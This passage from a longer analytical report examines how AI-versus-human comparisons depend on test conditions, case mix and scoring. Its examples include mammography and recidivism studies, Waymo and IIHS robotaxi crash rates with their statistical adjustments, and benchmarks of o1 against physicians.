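Evans and colleagues changed both the share of mammograms that showed cancer and the setting. They had to, because radiologists would notice if half of their real patients had cancer, and reading thousands of healthy mammograms in a laboratory would take too long. But simpler experiments have changed the share alone. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which people searched images for a target and missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16%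 when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, suggest that the radiologists studied by Gur and colleagues performed better in the clinic partly because they had computer-aided detection there but not in the laboratory. Gur's study may therefore have measured the loss of that tool as well as the effect of being tested. Soh and colleagues had ten experts each reread 200 of their own earlier cases, about a tenth of them with cancer. Five of the experts could also see the women's earlier images, and their new readings agreed with their clinical reports at 0.72 to 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The other five worked without the earlier images, and their agreement was 0.69. When a separate group read one set twice under identical conditions, their agreement was only 0.77, so most of the disagreement between the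 new readings and the clinical reports was ordinary inconsistency.

Where the test takes place seems to matter little. Soh and colleagues found no significant difference between tests in a laboratory and tests at the experts' usual workplace. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at clinics and also found no overall difference. In both places, though, the radiologists knew they were taking a test.

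### How the test conditions can change the winner

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a newer Swedish study, shows how this can affect a comparison with AI. The researchers took the mammograms of 379 women diagnosed with cancer within two years and 379 who stayed healthy. They had the original decisions from routine screening and asked three radiologists to read the same images again in a study. A commercial AI system also read them, with a threshold that earlier researchers had set to match radiologists' false-alarm rate in ordinary screening. For the human readings in the table, a woman counts as flagged if either of two radiologists saw something suspicious.

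| | Women with cancer flagged (of 379) | Healthy women flagged (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in routine screening | 241 | 17 |
| Radiologists in the study | 318 | 126 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

Compared with routine screening, the AI flagged 20 more women with cancer and slightly fewer healthy women. Compared with the radiologists in the study, it missed 57 more cancers. A company could therefore truthfully report that its software finds more cancers than radiologists do, while a critic could truthfully report the opposite about the same software and images.

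The critic would have to leave out the false alarms. Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 100 of them have cancer. At the rates in the table, radiologists in routine screening would flag about 64 of the women with cancer and 440 healthy women. At the rates in the study, they would flag 84 of the women with cancer but also about 3,300 healthy women, which is too many for any screening programme.

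Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the study and unintentionally lowered their threshold. That fits the earlier experiments, but they were also different people from the original radiologists and had no earlier images to compare, which probably explains some of their false alarms. An evaluator should report misses and false alarms together, and be suspicious of any laboratory study that reports only one.

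Instructions may not fix this. In *Imaging Technology and Practice Assessments*, a member of Gur's group warns that radiologists told to recall about 10% of women, as they would at work, may still behave differently than they do with real patients.

### Predicting who will reoffend

The radiology studies mostly changed several conditions at once. Studies of recidivism, or reoffending by people who have been through the criminal justice system, come closer to a controlled demonstration. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that people with no legal training could predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, a popular risk-assessment program. This cast doubt on whether such programs were worth using.

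Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment under similar conditions and got almost the same result. But in three other datasets, with different rates of reoffending, the algorithms beat the human participants. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, and the gap was especially large when Lin and colleagues removed this feedback.

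Feedback can raise participants' scores a lot by showing them how common reoffending is. Suppose 10 of 100 defendants reoffend. Participants who see the correct answer each time soon notice that "no" is usually right, and they would score 90% by always answering "no". Participants without feedback may expect far more people to reoffend. If they say "yes" for 40 defendants and catch 8 of the 10 who do, they wrongly accuse 32 others and miss 2, for a score of only 66%. They are good at telling the two groups apart but don't know how common reoffending is, whereas an algorithm learns the rate from past cases.

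Participants in the original study had an advantage over judges, because they learned immediately after each decision whether they were right about the defendant reoffending. They also had a disadvantage, because they saw only a few facts about each defendant. The algorithms were still more accurate when people had a fuller file. Big Think's *It’s pre-crime time again. (See Minority Report.)* gives the scores for one tool, the LSI-R, in a test with a large amount of case information. The tool predicted future crimes correctly 62% of the time, compared with 57% for people. It predicted a return to prison correctly 74% of the time, compared with 58% for people.

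More realistic conditions therefore don't always improve human performance. Carvalho and colleagues may be right that Microsoft's ban lowered the doctors' scores, but normal conditions might not have closed the gap. Researchers who worked on the earlier study contested the recidivism results, according to Scientific American, and a test of lay people can't show how well an experienced judge would do.

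### Comparing ability and comparing safety

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone knows or can do, from performance, what they do when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates this with babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer when an object in a puppet show floats in mid-air, as though surprised. They apparently know that things fall, and drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

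Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" if it allows for such limits, and describes three ways to do so. The first is to give the machine a human limit, for example by blurring its images as an eye would. The second is to give people a machine's limit. Some image-recognition programs must choose from a fixed list of labels, which makes it less absurd that they identify a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle. When people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. The third is to adapt the task to each side, much as psychologists reward rats with water and adults with money.

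Unfair conditions can also put the machine at a disadvantage. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses an experiment in which people did better than language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The paper adds that a model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can reason for longer.

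Firestone asks whether machines think as people do, which he separates from the engineering question of whether they work well. The distinction is still useful for deciding how to test them. An evaluator comparing ability should put equal constraints on people and machines, while one comparing safety should let both work as they normally would, because patients are affected by what a doctor or a program actually does.

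Microsoft's "raw human performance" suits a comparison of ability, though even there people can disagree about what equal constraints are. Neither the doctors nor the AI could consult books during the test, but a language model retains much more of what it has read than any doctor can. One could call that an unfair advantage or part of the model's ability. The question hardly matters in a comparison of safety, because the doctors should have their books, records, colleagues and usual workload, and the AI should have the time, budget and supervision it would have in the hospital.

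The normal conditions of human work include ones that make people perform worse. In Evans and colleagues' experiment, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic, but each of the six laboratory readers found the same seven of them. Radiologists were clearly able to see those seven, so finding them doesn't show that an AI is better at seeing cancers. But if the seven had belonged to real patients, the women would have gone home without a diagnosis, and software that flagged the cancers during an ordinary working day would have made screening safer.

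## Comparing crash rates on the same roads and by the same rules

A robotaxi fleet that has driven millions of miles has its own crash record, so an evaluator can compare it with human drivers without simulating or recruiting any. The human record comes from police reports, insurance claims and government traffic estimates, all collected for other purposes. The evaluator has to narrow both records to the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road, and each exclusion can change the result.

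### How to build a human crash rate

A crash rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The analyst decides which crashes, vehicles, roads and miles to include. The table lists some choices that make a comparison unfair.

| Choice | Whom it usually favours |
|---|---|
| Counting human crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them | Humans |
| Ignoring crashes that people never reported | Humans |
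| Including freeways when the robotaxis drive only on city streets | Humans |
| Using a whole city's average when the robotaxis work mostly in its busiest districts | Humans |
| Counting injuries when many robotaxis have nobody aboard | Robotaxis |

A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Official summaries often give only the number of crashes, which makes the wrong comparison easy to make. Waymo illustrates the problem with national figures for 2022, when American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet that crashed as often as the average human driver would seem to crash over 70% more often if it were compared with the 1.9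 figure.

Police databases also leave out vehicles that made no contact, and they treat a parked car as a fixed object. Waymo therefore drops crashes in which its own car made no contact or was legally parked. If a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi, just as it wouldn't count against a human driver who did the same.

A common objection to Waymo's results concerns the type of road they come from. Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* points out that Waymo's cars have driven mostly on city streets, while about a quarter of human driving takes place on highways and freeways. Waymo replied that it uses human figures for comparable driving. Its published human rates exclude freeways, which tend to have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them would probably have lowered the human rate and made the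 robotaxis look worse. The objection is still a good reason not to extend the results to freeways. Waymo got permission to carry passengers on freeways around three of its cities only in November 2025. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, gives separate human rates for freeways, but Waymo considers its own freeway mileage too small for a comparison.

### Crashes that people don't report

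NHTSA estimates that people fail to report about 60% of the crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure somebody. Robotaxi companies report far more of theirs, because NHTSA's Standing General Order has required them since 2021 to report each crash to the agency. Until June 2025, this included any physical contact. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

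An analyst can either add the human crashes missing from police records or remove the robotaxis' trivial ones. Waymo adds human crashes when it compares injuries. If 32% of injury crashes are missing, the recorded number is 68% of the true one, so the correction raises the human rate by 47%. In Waymo's latest figures, the corrected human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and the robotaxis' rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the robotaxis' rate would be 74% lower.

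Waymo acknowledges that people in its cities may report more or fewer crashes than the national estimate assumes. For serious injuries and airbag deployments, it uses police figures without correcting for unreported crashes, which probably favours humans. Readers need to know which figures are corrected. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* suggests that robotaxis are likely even safer than Waymo's figures show, because people leave so many crashes unreported. That may be true of the serious crashes, but the 82% reduction in injury crashes already accounts for unreported ones.

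### Weighting human driving by where the robotaxis go

Suppose people drive 80% of their miles in a city's quiet districts, where they have 2 crashes per million miles, and 20% downtown, where they have 7, for an average of 3. A robotaxi fleet that drives half its miles in each area has 3.6 crashes per million miles, so it seems to crash 20% more often than people. But people who split their miles evenly, as the robotaxis do, would have 4.5, so the robotaxis crash 20% less often than people would with the same mix of driving.

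Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, made this adjustment for Waymo, where all of them worked. They divided each county into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculated the human crash rate in each, and weighted it by the miles that Waymo's cars drove there:

adjusted human rate = sum of (robotaxi miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) / total robotaxi miles

In San Francisco, this raised the human rate of police-reported crashes from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. In Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix, the rate rose from 4.31 to 4.91. In Los Angeles, the rate of injury crashes rose by 34%, but the rate of serious ones hardly changed.

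The adjustment can also lower the human rate. Most of Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted human rate was then below the county average. The adjusted rate rose as the service spread to the crowded north-east of the city. In Chandler, Arizona, the adjustment made almost no difference.

Time of day matters less. About 41% of Waymo's miles in San Francisco fell between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% of human miles in 2016, the only year for which Chen and colleagues had such data. People crash more often at those hours, so weighting by time alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 12% for serious injuries. The researchers couldn't weight by place and time together, because no source broke down human miles by both.

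The cells are also fairly coarse. One may contain both a nightclub where robotaxis pick up passengers and a wide commuter road. The traffic data don't cover the smallest roads individually. Chen and colleagues think finer cells might show a larger effect.

### How the IIHS screened 736 incidents

The rates of 1.28 and 4.06 crashes per million miles quoted earlier come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026) compared Waymo with human drivers after excluding the robotaxis' trivial crashes.

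The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many described the same event, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that had happened off public roads, had occurred while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as one in which a parking gate's arm hit a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

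For each of these, the researchers read the company's description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They disregarded damage to expensive sensors, which a minor bump can break. They always counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but usually did not count one just because someone complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any case where they didn't until they did.

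The researchers judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 "maybe", and kept both groups, which made up 22% of all the incidents. Of these 159, 89 involved Waymo, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, a rate of 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude interstates and freeways.

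The screening has a large effect on the result. The table uses the study's counts to show what would have happened under other rules.

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly reportable and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All, including those judged not reportable | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

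Waymo's raw reports can't be fairly compared with police records, because the police records include hardly any minor collisions such as scraped bumpers. The comparison would make Waymo's cars appear to crash almost twice as often as people. But the table also shows how much the results depend on how three people read short and often partly redacted descriptions.

For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, about 203 of the 372 incidents would have to be reportable. That would mean the researchers wrongly rejected 139 of the 308 incidents they excluded, or 45%. They probably misjudged some, but it is hard to see how they could have misjudged that many in the same direction.

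Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against whether the reports noted police involvement. Police were involved in 68% of the incidents the researchers had judged reportable, 42% of the "maybe" group and 16% of those they had rejected. The researchers took this as a sign that their method overcounts robotaxi crashes, but the figures don't clearly support that because the rejected group is so large. Counting every incident with police involvement would give about 180 for all companies, slightly more than the 159 they kept. The totals are close enough to suggest that the screening was reasonable, although police may also be more likely to turn up when a robotaxi is involved.

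### San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin

The difference between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate varied greatly by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin.

The Austin figure rests on two crashes in 555,000 miles. At the human rate, one would expect 1.9. With one crash fewer, Waymo would have been 48% better than humans, and with one more, 55% worse. The result therefore says almost nothing about how well the cars drove there. (The IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a press release, gives 4% for Austin, apparently because of rounding.)

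San Francisco is more interesting because Waymo had 16 million miles and 25 crashes there. The low figure of 35% seems to come mainly from the human crash rate used for comparison. Teoh and colleagues calculated that rate using official mileage for the whole urban area, which includes Oakland and other places across the bay, while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco. The table compares Waymo's rate of 1.56 with that rate and with the two human rates that Chen and colleagues calculated for the county.

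| Human drivers | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Whole urban area | 2.40 | 35% |
| San Francisco County | 5.86 | 73% |
| San Francisco County, weighted by where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 81% |

The comparison is rough, because Chen and colleagues used only passenger vehicles and crashes from 2022. Still, the choice of boundary more than doubles the human rate, a larger change than a few misjudged incidents could cause. In Phoenix, the three human rates are much closer together (4.63, 4.31 and 4.91), and Waymo's advantage is 74% to 78%, depending on which rate is used. So the gap between the two cities in the IIHS study probably doesn't mean that Waymo's cars drive much worse in San Francisco.

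The official mileage estimate for Phoenix fell by almost a fifth in 2024, and the one for San Francisco rose by more than a quarter, perhaps because of an error or a change in how the states report. Teoh and colleagues tested whether these changes affected their overall conclusions and found that they didn't. Arizona requires people to report crashes that cause over $300 of damage, while the threshold in California and Texas is $1,000. The lower threshold could add minor human crashes to the Phoenix figure and make Waymo look better.

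### Slow roads and empty cars

Even with freeways excluded, Waymo's cars and human drivers crashed on different kinds of roads. About 48% of Waymo's 64 crashes occurred where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Police hadn't recorded the limit for almost a quarter of the human crashes, but leaving those out raises the human share only to 10%.

Nobody knows how many miles people drove at each speed limit, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate a separate crash rate for each. The difference in speeds could bias the comparison in either direction. Crowded city streets produce many minor crashes per mile, which would make Waymo look worse in a count of all crashes. High speeds make crashes more severe, so a fleet that rarely drives fast should have fewer serious injuries however well it drives. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark,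 41% compared with 27% for human drivers, which fits its late operating hours.

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, which left fewer people to hurt. Of the crashes with an empty Waymo, 81% caused no injury, compared with 55% of those with somebody aboard.

By a rough calculation, empty cars seem to explain only a modest part of the difference, though the numbers are small. Waymo had 21 crashes with an injury or with unknown injuries, 15 among its 33 occupied cars and 6 among its 31 empty ones. If the empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as the occupied ones, they would have had about 14 such crashes, for a total of 29. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.42 to 0.58 per million miles. The human rate, counted in the same way, is 1.71, so Waymo's advantage would shrink from 75% to 66%.

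Waymo makes a similar argument using airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Its latest figures show 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, the same as the reduction in injury crashes.

Robotaxis also drive empty to reach their next passenger, so replacing one human mile may take more than one robotaxi mile. At the crash rates in the IIHS study, robotaxis would have to drive 3.2 miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of crashes went up.

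### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The company published the table's results in September. The human column shows Waymo's adjusted estimate of how many crashes average drivers would have had over the same distance. Some of the counts were calculated from the differences and percentages on Waymo's website.

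| Crashes with | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three crashes instead of 58 is a very large difference, but missing information can easily distort such a small count. Waymo counts an injury as serious only if it is recorded that way in the police report, and marks the case as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time. Its figures to December 2025 also imply three serious crashes, over 170.7 million miles. Waymo therefore seems to have driven about 100 million more miles without confirming another serious crash, while average drivers would have had about 20 over that distance. Police reports may still be missing for some recent cases. If three of those turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be large, at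 90%.

Waymo does best at junctions, where it had 15 injury crashes compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. Its advantage is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The IIHS study found the same weakness. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers hit them from behind only 40% less often, and the 40% difference could be due to chance.

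The earlier study by Waymo's Kusano and colleagues (2025) used the same method on 56.7 million miles of driving and divided crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it too found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Single-vehicle crashes with injuries also fell significantly.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims can be compared without knowing which crashes were reported to the police. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a group from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers.

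A liability claim is one that somebody else makes against the vehicle's insurer. If another car runs into a robotaxi waiting at a red light, the crash will usually lead to no such claim, but it would count in the IIHS study. Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of that study's 64 crashes, so it isn't surprising that Waymo's advantage is larger in liability claims.

Di Lillo and colleagues also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have safety features such as automatic braking. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so its advantage is unlikely to come merely from running new cars. The claims data for human drivers is less closely tied to location than police reports are, because insurers record where a policyholder lives rather than where each crash happened. The researchers weighted these home areas by where Waymo drives but didn't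 separate freeways from streets.

### Where the studies agree

The table puts the main results side by side. The first row is Waymo's study from 2024, also by Kusano and colleagues.

| Study | Million miles | Treatment of unreported crashes | All crashes or property claims | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 | Adds missing human crashes | 55% lower | 80% lower |
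| Di Lillo and colleagues, 2024 | 25.3 | Uses insurance claims | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | Removes trivial robotaxi crashes | 68% lower | 81% lower |
| Waymo, September 2026 | 271.3 | Adds missing human crashes | – | 82% lower |

The studies agree that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than average drivers in the same areas. Teoh and colleagues argue that several methods with different weaknesses make stronger evidence than one. This is persuasive here because an error in the estimate of unreported human crashes would affect Waymo's figures but not the IIHS study, and a careless reading of crash descriptions would affect only the IIHS study.

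However, the close match between 80%, 81% and 82% is partly luck. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study uses 1.27, less than a fifth as high. Waymo also defines an injury more broadly, so it reports a rate of 0.67 for its own cars there, compared with 0.31 in the IIHS study. The resulting reductions are 90% in Waymo's figures and 76% in the IIHS study. The general size of the advantage is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage.

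The studies also share some sources of error, because all four use the mileage Waymo publishes and all but the insurance study use the crash reports it files. Companies don't always report fully. NHTSA found that Cruise had left out details of its San Francisco pedestrian crash. But Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than threefold to produce the whole difference in the IIHS study.

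*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the mileage problem by comparing each crash type's share of the total. If one type falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share falls too. The results fit Waymo's large reductions at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes. The method covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than human drivers.

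Gizmodo describes a study that matched automated and human-driven vehicles in similar crash situations. The automated vehicles generally did better, but their accident rate was 5.25 times that of human-driven vehicles at dawn and dusk, and almost twice as high when turning. The figures cover automated vehicles as a group, not just Waymo's driverless cars, so they don't directly contradict the results at junctions. They are still a reason to test dawn, dusk and turning separately.

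All of these comparisons use the average driver as the benchmark. Teoh and colleagues consider that legitimate but add that beating the average doesn't make a fleet "safe". *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* instead compared early robotaxis with human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco, who are more like the drivers a robotaxi replaces. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers. Waymo would like a larger comparison of this kind but says no public source has the crash and mileage data for it.

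### Why 50 million miles say little about deaths

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes among Waymo's driverless cars, but deaths are so rare that a fleet with average human drivers might easily have had none either.

Human drivers in the study had 4,895 fatal crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, that rate predicts:

0.022 × 50 = 1.1 fatal crashes

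If such crashes occur independently of each other, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e to the power of minus the expected number:

P(no fatal crashes) = e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of a perfect record over that distance, and a fleet with twice the human rate would have about an 11% chance. The data can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate more than about 2.7 times the human one.

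A perfect record becomes convincing only after about 136 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would be expected to have 3 fatal crashes and would have a 5% chance of having none. Few fleets will drive that far without a fatal crash, though, because other drivers can cause them too. If the robotaxis' true rate is half the human rate, the fleet would need to drive roughly 900 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual level of confidence, that its rate is lower at all.

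Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers even its current mileage too small for a statistically significant result. It counts them with serious injuries instead, which is sensible because leaving them out could make a system with few serious injuries but many deaths look safer than it is. The combined result still doesn't show that deaths have fallen by 95%, since almost all the crashes in the human figure may have been nonfatal.

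Waymo also cites its simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler. These can suggest that the cars would prevent deaths, but they can't include deaths in situations nobody thought to simulate.

Waymo explains that once the human record is much larger than the robotaxis', adding more human miles barely reduces the uncertainty. Precision is limited by the number of robotaxi miles, so comparing with the whole country instead of one city would add almost no precision and would match the roads less well.

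### What the RAVE checklist requires

A group of researchers published the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) in 2025 to make such studies more consistent. They included Teoh and Kidd of the IIHS as well as several Waymo employees, so the outside study and the company's own follow partly the same advice. Among other things, the checklist asks researchers to:

- use comparable crashes on both sides, and deal with the differences in what people and companies report
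- make sure that the crashes and the miles cover the same driving
- account for geography, road type, driving conditions and the vehicle's operating domain
- give results as crashes per mile, not miles between crashes

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the checklist to argue that dividing crashes by mileage isn't enough. A company can count its miles exactly and still compare them with human miles on other roads.

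The last requirement in the list matters because miles between crashes can mislead, even though that figure is just 1 divided by crashes per mile. In the checklist's example, one system drives 1 million miles per crash, compared with 750,000 for humans, and another drives 500,000, compared with 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than humans do, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

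Neither the IIHS nor Waymo fully matches the driving conditions of humans and robotaxis. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their human drivers cover a wider area than the robotaxis, and Waymo's published rates don't adjust for time of day. In both cases, the human data needed for a closer match were missing or hard to assemble. When the right choice was unclear, Teoh and colleagues chose the one less favourable to the robotaxis, such as counting every "maybe" as a crash.

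### Tesla's comparisons

Tesla's safety claims are harder to judge by these rules. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software needs a driver who watches the road and can take over, so its crash figures describe a person and a machine working together. If the driver prevents a crash that the software was about to cause, the software's error doesn't appear in those figures. A comparison with people driving alone can show whether the combination is safer, but not how the software would perform without a driver.

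In its early reports on Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, Tesla published the number of miles driven between crashes, counting mainly crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint. It compared this figure with a national average for all crashes that the police recorded. Critics objected that the national average included many milder crashes, and that people used Autopilot mostly on motorways.

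The human rates above show how much such a mismatch could matter. In Waymo's cities, average drivers have about 1.06 crashes in which their own airbag deploys per million miles. The IIHS study's human rate for all police-reported crashes is 4.06. A car exactly as safe as the average driver would seem about 74% safer if somebody compared only its airbag crashes with all police-reported human crashes.

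Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Critics who want a crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis have to estimate the miles. A fleet with 10 reported crashes and an estimated 500,000 to 1 million miles could have a rate anywhere from 10 to 20 crashes per million miles.

Anyone comparing crash rates would also have to screen out trivial contacts, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo. That works only where the company makes its crash descriptions public, and some of the descriptions in NHTSA's database are fully redacted.

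## Matching and scoring medical cases and programming tasks

Analysts can weight human crash rates by where robotaxis drive. Researchers who compare AI with doctors or programmers have to match the cases too, but they also have to decide which answers count as right, and either choice can change whether the AI or the humans score higher.

### How the mix of cases can reverse the result

Suppose an AI and a group of physicians diagnose the same patients (all numbers here are invented). On common, easy cases, the physicians get 4% wrong and the AI 8%. On rare, hard cases, the physicians get 60% wrong and the AI 20%. The table shows the errors per 1,000 patients in each of three places.

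| Source of the cases | Hard cases | Physicians' errors | AI's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General practice | 50 | 68 | 86 |
| Referral clinic | 200 | 152 | 104 |
| Collection of published puzzles | 1,000 | 600 | 200 |

The AI makes two thirds fewer errors than the physicians on the puzzles but about a quarter more in general practice, although nobody's skill has changed. The two sides make equally many errors when the share of hard cases is:

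break-even share = deficit on easy cases / (deficit on easy cases + lead on hard cases) = 4 / (4 + 40) ≈ 9%

A hospital can work out the errors to expect with its own patients if researchers publish separate results for easy and hard cases, but not if they publish only a single average or test no easy cases.

### Puzzle cases with no healthy patients

The journal cases that Microsoft used to test MAI-DxO belong in the last row of the table. Every patient in them has a disease unusual enough to publish. A doctor who says "it's probably a virus, come back in a week" is right about most coughs in general practice but would always be wrong here. A program that suspects a rare disease in everybody would lose no points for it, because the test includes no healthy patients to misdiagnose.

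*Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* (Xi, 2026) found that the tests and referrals language models recommended across 200 cases cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Some of the extra tests may have been worth the money, but a collection of puzzles can't show which ones were wasted on healthy people. Microsoft counted the cost of tests, but only for patients who had a condition to diagnose.

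A supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists eight comparisons of physicians and AI. The AI did better in all eight, but most used simulated patients or tidied case histories. One of the more realistic comparisons used 311 cases from emergency department records, and the AI diagnosed 87.8% correctly, compared with 78.1% for physicians. The AI's lead therefore extends to cases drawn from real records, although those cases covered only eight diagnoses, and a program generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries.

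### Four conditions for fair scoring

Matching the cases is not enough if the two sides' answers are marked differently. A fair comparison needs:

- the same cases for both sides
- the same graders, who don't know which side wrote an answer
- the same definition of failure
- a ground truth (the answers that count as correct) that neither side helped to write

Few studies meet all four conditions, and the exceptions usually affect one side more than the other.

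### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is a widely reported comparison based on six experiments with OpenAI's o1 models, which are now old.

| Experiment | Cases | o1 models | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles from a medical journal | 143 | Listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% | Did worse on the 101 cases that they had also attempted |
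| Written reasoning about virtual patients | 20 | 78 of 80 answers perfect | 28 of 80 perfect (senior physicians) |
| Decisions about tests and treatment | 5 | 89% of points | 34% of points |
| Diagnosis from case histories | 6 | 97% of points | 74% of points |
| Estimating the probability of disease | 5 | Estimates varied less | Estimates varied more |
| Emergency room patients, on arrival | 76 | Right or very close in 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

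The researchers recruited physicians to compete with the model only for the emergency room experiment. For the other five experiments, they took the physicians' scores from earlier studies. The 74%, for example, comes from a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Three of the eight comparisons in the *Nature Medicine* list also supplied physician scores for this comparison, so the list contains fewer independent groups of physicians than it seems to.

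The physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so they are a kind of historical control. The physicians and the model had the same cases and scoring guides, but the graders marked the model's answers without any physicians' answers among them. If graders had become more generous since then, only the model would have benefited. Brodeur and colleagues could have tested for this by mixing some of the physicians' old answers with the model's.

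The physicians' 34% may also reflect how the answers were scored. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that one question about a patient losing weight offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted none for unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen earned one point, and so did asking whether the patient could afford food. A model that lists everything will collect most of the points, more than a physician can get by naming only the four tests worth doing first.

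In one of the journal puzzles, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark. This means that the 89% and 34% scores partly measure how much each side wrote, though it doesn't prove that the model reasons worse than physicians.

allenlimd also notes that the model's lead was smaller or absent where long lists helped less. It wasn't significantly better than physicians at naming the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Nor was its lead of 97% to 74% statistically significant, since there were only six cases.

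### The emergency room comparison

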